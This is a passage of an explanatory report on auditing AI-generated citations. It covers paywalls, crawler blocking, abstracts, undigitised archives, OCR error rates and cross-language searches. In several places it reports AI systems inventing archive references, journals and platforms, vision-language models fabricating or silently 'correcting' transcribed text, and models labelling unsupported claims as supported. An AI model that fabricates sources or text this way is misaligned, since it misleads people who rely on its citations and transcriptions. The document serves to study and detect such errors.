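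An AI that works from a search index can cite a page that the verifier is not allowed to open. HasData ran ten queries in Google's AI Mode and found 52 cited sites that were also in its own sample. More than half of them banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 15 percent of the whole sample. Ten queries is very few, but the result is what one would expect if Google's AI draws on pages that its search crawler collected with permission. An auditor who counts a site's refusal against the AI would then penalise it for citing established publishers.

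Some publishers have also switched from blocking specific programs to blocking every program that isn't on an approved list. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that People Inc. went from blocking roughly 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000 when it made this change. Such a site would block a verifier that a university wrote for its own use, even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

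These defences also block people and archives. An access-management company explains in a Scholarly Kitchen guest post (2026) that strict bot controls block readers who come through a library's proxy server, because many devices then appear to share one address. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory relays a 2025 report that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a leading open-access publisher.

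A verifier could get past some blocks by identifying itself as an ordinary browser, but that would override the site's deliberate refusal and tends to provoke more refusals. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample switched from partly allowing the crawler to banning it completely. If people can read a page for free, the auditor can open it by hand.

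### A test with 102 known articles

The clearest measurement of the effect of access comes from meteorology. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz and others had already assembled 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023 that use the phrase, so the researchers knew what a search should find.

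In late July and early August 2026, five tools searched for these articles using the same prompt. Three were online assistants that search the web and write a report. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate a browser there.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
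| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude web interface | 7 |
| At least one of the five | 57 |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so some of the 45 that no tool found may be among the 19 it didn't name. The tools found 78 percent of the articles from 2020 onward, compared with 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran each coding agent twice with the same prompt, once with the browser's cookies cleared and once with the first author signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, which hold 62 of the articles. Codex found 21 of those without the login and 53 with it, while Claude Code found 12 and 53.

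Some websites block automated readers even from articles that are free to read. The American Meteorological Society's journal articles become free after one year, but without the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles because the website blocked its automated requests. Codex, which the site let in, found 8. An auditor using Claude Code could therefore have recorded an access failure for an article that a person, or an auditor using Codex, could have read.

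Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, and did the same to Claude Code after 15 results. Web of Science, a subscription index, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. For articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, Wiley's site offers the body only as page images, which a text search can't read. The researchers' own PDFs of all 102 articles contained searchable text.

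This study measures how well agents find articles, whereas a verifier usually starts with a title or an address. The verifier therefore doesn't need an index of every article's full text and would avoid part of the test's difficulty. Subscriptions and blocks on programs would still stop it. The login also gave the agents access to Web of Science, but its 11 results can explain only a small part of the gains of 40 and 64 articles.

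The comparison of five tools is weaker evidence than the login test because the researchers didn't control login and browser state consistently across tools. Each tool also ran only once, on a single topic, so the differences between them could come from their settings or from chance. The login test holds the tool and the prompt constant, but signing in both unlocked subscriptions and got the agents past sites that had blocked them. Al Kalbani and colleagues can't say how much each effect contributed. Even so, the jump from 15 to 79 is too large to dismiss, and it means that whether an agent can reach a paper depends heavily on whose browser it is using.

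### How much can be read for free

The retrieval test by Mocan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often money is the barrier. At least 69 percent of the references had a free copy, including copies that their tool missed. This figure assumes that every download was the right paper, but a check of titles suggested that 7 percent of the downloads were not. Only 23 percent of the references clearly had no free copy.

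Sadeghi and colleagues obtained the full text of 80.8 percent of the 412 papers cited in a benchmark of scientific claims. Three quarters of those texts came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Mocan and colleagues reached only 35 percent of their biomedical references. Access rates can differ by a factor of two between samples from similar fields, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for a new set of citations.

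### What an abstract can settle

The abstract is usually available even when the full text isn't. Sadeghi and colleagues found abstracts for 94.9 percent of the papers in their study, including 74 whose full text they couldn't get.

Suppose an AI cites the 2021 review for the claims that 31 percent of sampled wells exceeded the nitrate limit and that the median well was 14 metres deep. If the abstract gives the 31 percent figure, that confirms that the review reports it, but not that the AI kept the qualifications, which are often in the body. If the abstract leaves out well depth, that is no evidence against the second claim, because abstracts omit most such details. Only a contradiction in the abstract would count against a claim. A share of 13 percent, for example, would be evidence against the AI's 31, although the paper might report both figures for different groups of wells.

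Sadeghi and colleagues compared abstracts and full texts as evidence on 91 test claims. GPT-5.4 read the abstracts and settled 61 claims, 57 of them correctly. For the other 30, the program moved on to the full text, where GPT-4 read the passages most similar to each claim and judged the claim against them. It reached the right verdict on 13 claims, rightly left 9 undecided, wrongly left 1 undecided, and gave a wrong verdict on 7 that it should have left undecided. By this count, adding the full text raised accuracy from 80 to 87 percent.

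The test probably overstates how useful abstracts are. Its answer key is based on what the abstract shows, so if the full text settled a claim that the abstract left open, the correct verdict would count as an error. Some of the seven mistakes may be of this kind. A language model also wrote the false claims by negating true ones, and a negated main finding is easier to catch in an abstract than a wrong sample size. For claims about details, an auditor should expect to settle fewer than two thirds from abstracts.

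The choice of model also matters. On a larger set of 565 claims, judged from the abstract alone, GPT-5.4 was undecided about 33 percent of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled as "supported" 34 percent of the claims that the abstract left open. A cautious model only causes extra reading when the full text is available, but nobody reads further when the paper is paywalled, so a false "supported" goes uncorrected.

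Counting abstracts that don't address a claim as contradicting it would badly distort a count of bad citations. *MagTrace* (2026) used abstracts to check the papers that AI systems cited for claims about magnetic order in materials. When the system ran a single search before answering, 65 of 1,274 abstracts (5 percent) contradicted the claim. With a full research agent, 36 of 550 (7 percent) did. In both cases, more abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it, so combining the two groups would have more than doubled the number of apparent contradictions.

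### Other versions of the text

A preprint, the version that authors post before peer review, can show that they made the claim by a certain date. Reviewers may later have had them rerun an analysis or drop a result, so finding the AI's figure in a preprint supports the attribution but doesn't prove that the figure is in the journal version. If the preprint lacks the figure, that proves even less, because the authors may have added it in revision. Mocan and colleagues advise caution with preprints for this reason, and add that copyright agreements often restrict their use. The preprint is better evidence than the journal version if the AI read the preprint but cited the journal, because it shows the text the AI read.

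The author's accepted manuscript is the text after peer review but before the publisher typesets it. Universities and research funders keep many of these in free repositories, sometimes after a delay. The manuscript's findings should normally match those in the published article, so an auditor can usually use a complete manuscript as evidence against a claim as well as for it. It won't have the journal's page numbers or any later corrections. A publisher's preview is published text, but an auditor can use it to settle only claims about the pages it shows.

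Library access gives the auditor the published article itself. Many library licences restrict automated downloading, so the auditor should check whether the licence allows a program to fetch articles. If it doesn't, a person can sign in and read the relevant passage.

Some publishers license their text to an AI company and supply it through a connector, which the company's models can query. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* describes news outlets that ban all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allow because of such an agreement. An AI with a licence can quote an article that a verifier built on a rival's model can't open. A connector may also return only selected passages, which can confirm that a claim is in the article but can't show that it's missing from the rest. Mocan and colleagues consider agreements with each publisher the cleanest legal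 route, but say they don't scale, especially for researchers without institutional backing.

### When the record is confirmed and the text is closed

If the auditor has only a catalogue entry whose title, authors, journal and year match the AI's reference, the verdict is "exists but unread", whatever the barrier. A refusal from the publisher's site is not enough for this verdict, because the AI could still have invented the address. The same is true of the blocked pages among the links that Rao and colleagues labelled UNKNOWN.

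Some evaluations don't distinguish references that don't exist from those that readers can't access. *CiteLLM* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reference as valid if it is real and accessible from a public academic repository. By this measure, 74 percent of ChatGPT's references were valid, but the other 26 percent could be invented or could be real papers behind a paywall. The paper's own system scored 100 percent, but it searches only open preprint servers, so it could hardly have returned a paywalled paper.

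If the auditor can read only the abstract and the claim appears there, "supported" is a fair verdict for the main result, with a note that nobody checked the body. If the abstract contradicts the claim, the auditor can report the contradiction but should get the full text before ruling "not supported". If the abstract doesn't address the claim, the paper remains marked "exists but unread".

The audit record should name the barrier, the date, the program that was blocked and any version someone did read. For the 2021 review, it might read: "Catalogue entry matches; publisher charges for the text; abstract gives 31 percent but not the season or the type of well." The next person would know that the paper is real, that the figure is in it, and that it would take 40 dollars or a library card to find out whether the figure is for farm wells.

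## Books and archives that are undigitised or badly scanned

A library card lets the auditor avoid a publisher's charge only if someone has digitised the text. The 2004 book in the wells example may exist only in print, and the agency may have kept a single typed copy of its 1987 report. A document with no digital copy is the hardest to check, followed by a scan that copyright law keeps the public from reading, a readable scan with no searchable text, and a scan whose searchable text is full of errors. These errors are the easiest barrier to overlook, because the auditor has something to read and may not notice what is wrong with it.

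### How much is still only on paper

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps the permanent records of the federal government. According to NARA's *Record Group Explorer*, about 462 million scanned pages were online in April 2026, or 3.78 percent of an estimated 12.2 billion pages of text. NARA estimates the total by multiplying the volume of its textual records in cubic feet by an average of 2,500 pages per cubic foot. NARA's *National Archives by the Numbers* gives 500 million digitised pages and 13.5 billion pieces of paper, or about 3.7 percent.

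The *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* of the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sets a target of 750 million pages online by 2030. NARA has added 60 million pages in each of the last few years, and at that pace, scanning its remaining paper records would take more than two centuries. For now, researchers can see most of those records only by visiting a reading room or ordering copies, according to NARA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026).

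The National Archives in the UK estimates that people can view or download around 7 percent of its records online. On an earlier page, it gave the figure as "over 5%". It also says that companies such as Ancestry and Findmypast have digitised some of the records, including censuses, and usually charge to show them. An auditor who needs one of those records may also face a paywall.

These shares probably understate an auditor's chances of finding a cited record online, because archives tend to scan their most popular records first, and books and websites also cite those records most. A cabinet paper from 1940 is much more likely to be online than an agency's field notes on farm wells.

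Books are in a better position. HathiTrust, a digital library run jointly by research libraries, holds more than 19 million scanned volumes. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure* reports that readers in the United States can open roughly 38 percent of them and readers elsewhere roughly 24 percent. Both figures are shares of HathiTrust's collection, so they don't show what proportion of all books has been scanned.

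Google is still scanning library books. In fall 2025, Penn Libraries completed an agreement with the company and began selecting 350,000 items. Large research libraries therefore probably still hold many unscanned books, although a scan of another library's copy may already be online.

### Scans the public may not read

Most of HathiTrust's volumes are closed to readers because of copyright or privacy, but anyone can search their full text. Google's *About the Library Project* describes a similar arrangement for books still in copyright, where a search shows a few snippets (short extracts around the search term) unless the rightsholder allows more. If Google knows of a book but hasn't scanned it, Google Books shows only basic bibliographic details, so an entry there doesn't mean the text has been searched.

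Auditors used to have another way to read such books. Under controlled digital lending, a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one reader at a time in place of the paper copy. The Internet Archive ran the best-known service. In June 2020, after the Archive had temporarily lifted its lending limits during the pandemic, Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued it.

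A federal appeals court ruled for the publishers on 4 September 2024. The ruling became final when the Internet Archive did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP Celebrates Final Victory in Infringement Case Against Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive (2024) said it would keep removing books from lending when the association's members ask.

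The suit named 127 books, which Publishers Weekly (2024) describes as a sample of more than 33,000 titles from the four publishers. Court filings suggested that the Archive's collection held over 3.6 million works that might be in copyright. Neither number is a count of books removed. An auditor looking for a 2004 book that anyone could borrow online for a few minutes in 2022 may now find only a catalogue entry and a search box.

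AI research may restore access to some of this material. NISO (2026), a standards body for libraries and publishers, reports that HathiTrust has received a grant to make its collection available to researchers who use AI for purposes such as text mining. Such a service could in principle confirm that a sentence appears in a restricted book without displaying the book. It isn't yet clear whether the service will offer this, or whether someone checking an AI's citations would be allowed to use it.

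### What a catalogue entry or a snippet proves

An auditor who can't open a document can still learn something from the records that describe it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | A book with this title, author, date and length exists | Whether the claim is in it |
| Table of contents | The book has a chapter on the subject, starting on a given page | The chapter's figures and conclusions |
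| Search snippet | These words occur in the book | The surrounding sentences, which may qualify or reject them |
| Archival finding aid | The archive holds a folder with this title and these dates | Usually, which documents are in the folder |

A catalogue entry is more useful for catching errors than for confirming claims. If the AI cites page 412 of a book with 280 pages, the page reference is wrong, at least for that edition. A table of contents allows a similar check. If the AI cites page 143 of the 2004 book for the nitrate figure, and that page falls in a chapter on fertiliser, the reference is plausible. If it falls in a chapter on irrigation law, the auditor has a reason to look harder, though the figure could still be there.

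A snippet reading "31 percent of the wells tested exceeded the limit" shows that the book contains the figure, but the next sentence might say that the wells were shallow and in two counties, or that later surveys found the figure much too high. The auditor can often see more of the page by searching the same book for words that a qualification would contain, such as "shallow" or "counties". If a search returns another snippet from that page, the auditor can piece together a fair part of the passage.

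A finding aid is an archivist's guide to a collection, usually listing its series, boxes and folders. Much of an archive's online catalogue consists of such descriptions. Each page in the catalogue of The National Archives describes a record and how to see it, but doesn't contain the record. NARA arranges its holdings by the organisation that produced them, so Record Group 29 contains the records of the Bureau of the Census. An AI that cites "Record Group 29" for a census memo has the right group, but anyone who knows the numbering could cite it without having seen a memo.

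### Archive references that AI invents

The ICRC warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that never existed. Vergano gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC attributes this to chatbots doing no research and always producing an answer. That is out of date for assistants that search the web, and current models can decline to answer. But web search helps less with archives than with journals, because most archival records aren't online. A model looking for a document in an unscanned box will find little except other references, whose format is easy to imitate.

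An invented journal article is fairly easy to detect. Many libraries hold the journal, indexes list its articles, and each volume has a table of contents. If an AI cites pages 112 to 131 of volume 36 and a different article appears on those pages, the reference is almost certainly wrong.

An archival record may exist in only one copy, which no publisher ever listed. The finding aid might describe its folder only as "Correspondence, 1985–1989". A catalogue search for the title of a memo in that folder would return nothing, even if the AI's reference were correct. This is why Sarah Falls's staff at the Library of Virginia find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

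Some records don't have even a folder description. NARA aims to have 85 percent of its unclassified holdings processed, which broadly means arranged and described for researchers. The auditor may also have searched the wrong institution. According to the National Archives' *UK Archives Sector Survey 2025 United Kingdom Report* (2025), it is difficult to know how many archive services the UK has, although a national directory lists 2,500 archive collections.

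Old references can stop working too. NARA has cancelled several record groups. It merged some of their records into other groups and reclassified others as temporary, which means it no longer keeps them. A historian's footnote from 1970 could therefore have been accurate when written but lead nowhere today. An AI that copies the footnote will look as if it made the reference up. For this sort of reason, the ICRC advises people to look into the administrative history of a reference.

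The ICRC also recommends its online catalogue, its archivists and published scholarship that cites its records accurately. Archivists can settle some cases quickly because they know whether their institution has ever used reference numbers of a given form, and they can check the folder itself. If they confirm that the series never existed, the reference is false as written, but the document it refers to may still exist under another number or in another building.

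### Page images with no text behind them

A scan is a set of images, so a text search finds nothing in it until a program runs OCR. On the publisher's site, the older *Weather* articles in the test with 102 known articles were scans without OCR.

A verifier may search a badly scanned file for "nitrate", find nothing and wrongly report that the document doesn't mention it. Searching for "the" would expose the problem, since every English report contains that word. A verifier can also compare the amount of extracted text with the number of pages. If a 200-page file yields 300 words, it needs OCR before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

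### How character errors defeat a search

Traditional OCR programs find the lines of text in an image and then recognise the characters from their shapes. The usual measure of their accuracy is the character error rate, or CER. To calculate it, testers compare the program's output with a correct transcription and count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

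S is the number of characters the program replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, and I the number it added. N is the number of characters in the correct transcription.

Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues, in *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, criticise the character error rate (CER) for giving every error the same weight. If OCR turns "31 percent" into "81 percent" on a page of 3,000 characters and makes no other mistake, the CER is about 0.03 percent, which is nearly perfect, even if the misread percentage is the only figure the auditor needs.

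Even a low character error rate (CER) can make a quotation hard to find by exact search. If OCR misreads each character independently with probability e, a search for a quotation of n characters succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n, because all n must be right. For a 60-character quotation, about ten words, that is roughly 30 percent at an error rate of 2 percent and 89 percent at 0.2 percent.

The auditor can do much better by searching for pieces of the quotation or by allowing a few mismatches (approximate or fuzzy matching). The same independence assumption applies to both methods in the table.

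| Error rate | Exact search, 60 characters | At least one of three 20-character pieces | 60 characters, up to three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 96% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 74% | 65% |

Both methods can produce false matches. A short phrase such as "exceeded the nitrate" may occur many times in a book about water. A search that tolerates three wrong characters will match "13 percent" or "81 percent" when the quotation has "31 percent". It can lead the auditor to the right passage, but the auditor then has to read the number from the image.

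Hyphens at line breaks can make a search fail even when every character was recognised correctly. If the printer split "nitrate" across two lines, the text may contain "ni-" and "trate", and an exact search for the word will miss it. A verifier should rejoin split words before it searches.

### Errors come in clusters

Errors in scanned text cluster where the ink has faded, the page curves into the binding or the scanner has cut off a margin. If a 100-page report has an average of 2 percent of characters wrong, and the errors are spread evenly, an exact search for a 60-character quotation succeeds about 30 percent of the time. If instead 90 pages have an error rate of 0.2 percent and ten damaged pages have 18.2 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but the search succeeds about 80 percent of the time, because it usually works on the good pages and almost never on the damaged ones.

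So the formula tends to overestimate the problems in a document as a whole and greatly underestimate those on its worst pages. An auditor who knows only the average error rate can't tell whether the quotation is on one of those pages.

OCR errors also follow patterns. Shim, who worked on a program for correcting OCR output, gives the examples of "rn" read as "m", "l" as "1" and "O" as "0" in worn print. Running the same OCR program on the same image again will probably repeat the mistake, but an auditor can search for predictable mistakes. For example, a search for "modem farming" may find a sentence about modern farming.

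Fuzzy search has limits on bad scans. *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016), a study of scanned Finnish newspapers, cites earlier work suggesting that fuzzy search should cope with OCR errors when more than about 80 percent of words are read correctly. On a poor newspaper collection, even impractically heavy use of fuzzy search gave only limited help with short queries. If errors are independent, OCR would read 80 percent of five-letter words correctly at a character error rate of about 4.4 percent, so a scan can fall below the threshold even when most of its letters are correct.

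### Models that write what they expect to see

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are replacing traditional OCR in many systems. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 175 pages from a microfilm archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Most of the archive is typewritten, and the scans are noisy and purely black and white. A typed agency report from 1987 that survives only on microfilm might look much the same.

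| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | Vision-language | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Gemma 4 | Vision-language | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen transcribes the typical page very well but fails badly on a minority of pages, as the gap between its median and mean CER shows. Gardella and colleagues write that vision-language models consistently outperform traditional OCR, but their results support this much better for medians than for means. DocTR has a lower mean CER than 9 of the 14 vision-language entries in the full comparison, including Qwen in reasoning mode.

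The two kinds of system also fail differently. When traditional OCR can't read a line, it often produces gibberish, which readers can at least recognise as an error. Gardella and colleagues instructed the models that accepted free-form prompts not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. For a region with no readable text, most models still produced plausible words, which differed from model to model. Some models added people to legible lists of names, and others replaced one person or country with another, usually where the image was clear. These examples come from a close reading of the output. The paper doesn't count such errors, so it can't show how often an auditor would encounter them.

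Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often systems correct altered text instead of copying it in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. They took 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5 percent of the characters and printed the result clearly. A faithful system should copy "prbolem" as it stands. On English pages with scrambled words, two traditional OCR programs and Gemini-3-Flash never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27 percent of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 59 percent. Errors also increased on unaltered words. For one model, the error rate on those words rose to more than seven times its rate on clean pages.

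Unfamiliar spellings in old books pose the same problem as artificial tests that scramble words on a clean modern page. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional text-recognition programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters in specially printed text, the models' median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for the traditional programs. On the real scans, Kraken, a traditional program trained on similar books, had the lowest error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek.

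Karamolegkou and colleagues also had a language model correct the OCR output without seeing the page. This improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but made the output of six of seven worse in Arabic. Even where it helps, the correction is a guess about what the page contains, so an auditor shouldn't treat the corrected words as the source's wording.

Handwriting is harder still. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that in December 2025, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 invented transcriptions of Latin court records, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to try. Gemini 3 Pro produced acceptable transcriptions for three test cases, returned nothing for two and gave the wrong number of lines for nine. These models all have successors, and the paper notes that Gemini was improving quickly. Models can also invent text when transcribing print. In *Multimodal LLMs for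 Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made up part of the title of a nineteenth-century German patent.

The results matter for audits because a verifier may use one of these models to read the page. Gardella and colleagues point out that names and dates are especially prone to error because the surrounding words do little to determine them. The same should be true of a figure like 31 percent. If the verifier's prompt already contains the claim, that can also push the model toward reading a blurred number as "31". It is safer to have the model transcribe the page without the claim in its prompt, then compare the transcription with the claim. A second, unrelated OCR program offers another check. Where the two transcriptions give different numbers, a person should look at the image.

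### When the right passage never comes up

A verifier rarely gives its language model all of a long document such as a book. It usually uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation, splitting the text into passages, retrieving the few that seem closest to the claim and having the model judge only those. If OCR has garbled the relevant passage, the verifier may retrieve others and conclude that the source doesn't support the claim.

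*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with OHRBench, a set of 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions about them. The pages come from textbooks, newspapers, legal documents and four other categories. The systems' answers scored an average of 36.1 out of 100 with corrected transcriptions of every page and 31.1 with the best OCR, a loss of 14 percent. When the researchers degraded the images until OCR errors affected more than 60 percent of the questions, most systems' performance fell by nearly half.

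The losses depended heavily on whether the answer was in plain text, a chart or a table. The retrieval score for plain text fell from 81.2 with the corrected transcription to 75.2 with the best OCR program for such text. For charts, that program scored 19.7, against 70.3 with the transcription. For tables, the score fell from 69.6 with the transcription to 59.8 with the best OCR program for tables. The 1987 report probably gives its well counts in a table, so an auditor is less likely to find them than to find a sentence in the text.

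OHRBench found that standard accuracy scores are a poor guide to retrieval. Better models have since replaced the ones it tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, but the finding has held up. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, a later benchmark with 11 kinds of difficult document, also found substantial retrieval failures where character and word error rates were low. A program can read every character in a table correctly and still attach the numbers to the wrong rows.

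### Verdicts, and when to ask for the page

As with a paywalled article, an auditor can mark a source "exists but unread" if a catalogue entry matches it or a finding aid lists the document itself. If the finding aid lists only a folder that might contain the document, the verdict is "not found" until someone opens the folder.

If a snippet contains the claim, an auditor can mark the claim "supported" for the words shown and note that nobody read the rest of the page. If the AI's claim is broader than the snippet, for example "farm wells" where the snippet has "the wells tested", the attribution remains unresolved, because the missing context could support or contradict the broader claim.

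A failed search is stronger evidence against a quotation when the search would rarely miss a real one. If 2 percent of the characters in a scanned text are wrong, an exact search for a 60-character quotation misses a real one 70 percent of the time. It would miss an invented quotation every time, which is only about 1.4 times as often, so the failure is almost no evidence that the quotation was invented. A search that allows three wrong characters misses a real quotation about 3 percent of the time if errors are independent, so its failure is roughly 31 times as likely for an invented quotation. The failure is considerably weaker evidence when errors cluster. If one page in ten is unreadable, the search will miss at least a tenth of real quotations, and the ratio can't exceed ten to one.

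An auditor can estimate how often searches of a particular scan miss text by searching for phrases known to be in the document, such as those quoted in reviews. If the search finds only 12 of 20 such phrases, its failure to find the AI's quotation is little evidence that the quotation is absent. Even with a good scan, someone has to read the images of the cited page and its neighbours, in the edition the AI cited, before marking a claim "not supported", because the AI may have paraphrased the passage or given the wrong page.

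Asking a library to copy a page makes sense when the claim matters, the free evidence has run out and the auditor knows which page to request. Libraries can fill a request for page 143 far more easily than a request for anything the book contains about wells. A snippet or table of contents often supplies the page number. Archives also handle such requests routinely. NARA answered 84,241 from people off site in 2024. For the 2004 book, the auditor should ask for the page with the 31 percent figure, the pages on either side and the chapter's notes, because the footnote leads to the 1987 report.

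## Original sources in other languages

An auditor may be unable to read the original page even when a library sends a perfect copy. Suppose the agency in the wells example wrote its 1987 report in German, while the 2021 review and the AI's claim are in English.

Language can cause the check to fail at four points. A verifier that searches only in English will probably miss a report written and titled in German. If the author's name comes from another alphabet, the catalogue may spell it differently from the AI. A verifier that finds the report may judge it by a machine translation that drops a qualification. If the AI quotes the report in English, the quotation is a translation, so searching the German text for it won't find it.

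### How much research is not in English

Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on biodiversity conservation published in 2014. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6 percent were not in English. The share is probably lower in subjects that depend less on local fieldwork, such as physics. For some topics it is much higher. According to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese.

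Critics have long faulted commercial indexes such as Web of Science and Scopus for covering few languages, as *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) notes. OpenAlex, one of the three indexes that Mocan and colleagues' tool searches, seems to do better. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the index, cites a manual check of 6,836 articles that suggests OpenAlex covers languages more evenly than Web of Science but labels too many documents as English. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found such errors in records from Indonesia, France and South Korea. A verifier that filters the index for French papers would miss a French paper labeled as English.

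*Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) reports that about 99 percent of nearly six million articles and reviews were in English. This figure understates how much non-English research OpenAlex holds, because the study counted only records that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science and left out a part of Web of Science with more non-English work.

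### Names and titles with several spellings

The Russian surname Щербаков can appear as Shcherbakov in an English catalogue, Schtscherbakow in a German one, Chtcherbakov in a French one and Ščerbakov in a scholarly bibliography. A verifier that searches for one spelling may miss the others. A title search can also fail if the AI translated the title. For example, an AI might cite a German report as "Nitrate Pollution of Agricultural Wells", a title that no catalogue contains.

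Volume numbers, page numbers, years and identifiers such as DOIs don't change in translation, so the auditor should search for those first, and then search a library catalogue in the country of publication, using the name in its original script and several likely versions of the title.

An AI agent could do the same, but current agents often pick the wrong languages. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions that require names from at least two languages. In one, the agent has to identify the town of Čelinac through a church and a person. In the database behind the test, the church has a usable name in French but not Serbian, and the person has one in Serbian but not French. Ten recent models answered between 33.8 and 69.7 percent of the questions correctly.

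Only 5.8 percent of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify came from agents that stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English. In 22.2 percent, the agent switched to a language that didn't help, and in 37.8 percent it tried some of the necessary languages but not all. The researchers chose questions that a simple search in one language can't answer, so ordinary references should be easier. Still, a verifier told to "search in other languages too" also needs to know which ones. For a cited document, the place of publication is usually the best clue.

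### Do search tools and AI models favour English?

Many AI systems retrieve a batch of documents and then use a second model, called a reranker, to choose which ones the language model will read. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favour English and the language of the question. When someone asks in English, both biases favour English documents.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, although most of the regions in the test were not English-speaking. For Russian queries, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4 percent of citations, while the leading Russian-language outlet received 2.2 percent.

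How much the number of sources varies by language depends on the product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked AI products three mental-health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

Citation counts alone can't distinguish a preference for English from the larger supply of English pages. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, isolated the preference by giving six open-weight models relevant English documents, then translating only the one the model should cite. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six, picked the correct document 85.9 percent of the time when it was in English, 77.4 percent when it was in French and 67.3 percent when it was in Swahili. In another test, with one relevant and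 one irrelevant document, the models made more mistakes when only the irrelevant one was in English. When the question was in another language, they tended to favour documents in that language.

These models are small or old by current standards, and the size of the effect may have changed. But the result means that an AI could have the German report in its context and still cite an English page.

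### A quotation translated there and back

Suppose the 1987 report contains this invented sentence: "Bis zu 31 Prozent der beprobten Brunnen dürften den Richtwert überschreiten." A careful translation would be "Up to 31 percent of the sampled wells probably exceed the guideline value." The AI quotes it as "About 31 percent of the wells tested exceed the legal limit." To look for the sentence, the verifier translates the quotation back into German and gets "Etwa 31 Prozent der untersuchten Brunnen überschreiten den gesetzlichen Grenzwert."

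| Original | AI's English | Back into German | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| der beprobten Brunnen (of the sampled wells) | of the wells tested | der untersuchten Brunnen | None |
| Bis zu (up to) | About | Etwa | A maximum becomes an estimate |
| dürften überschreiten (probably exceed) | exceed | überschreiten | The hedge disappears |
| den Richtwert (the guideline value) | the legal limit | den gesetzlichen Grenzwert | An advisory value becomes a binding one |

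An exact search for the German back-translation would fail, even if the AI had changed only the harmless word. The auditor should search for the parts that translation is least likely to alter, such as the number 31 near "Brunnen". Even "31 Prozent" is risky, because German official documents of the period often used "v. H." (vom Hundert, "of a hundred") where a modern writer would put "Prozent". Decimals also change, since 31.4 in English is 31,4 in German.

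Some units have no exact English equivalent. A report in German might say that farmers spread three Zentner of fertiliser per hectare. A Zentner is 50 kilograms in Germany but 100 in Austria and Switzerland. The obvious English translation, "hundredweight", means about 51 kilograms in Britain and 45 in the United States. Converting to kilograms preserves the claim if the translator has the right country, but writing "three hundredweight" changes it.

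Back-translation is useful for finding search terms but is poor evidence that a quotation is accurate. A program that mistranslates the German "Richtwert" as "limit" may translate "limit" back into "Richtwert", which hides the mistake. The auditor should compare the AI's English with the original German sentence.

### Tests of attribution across languages

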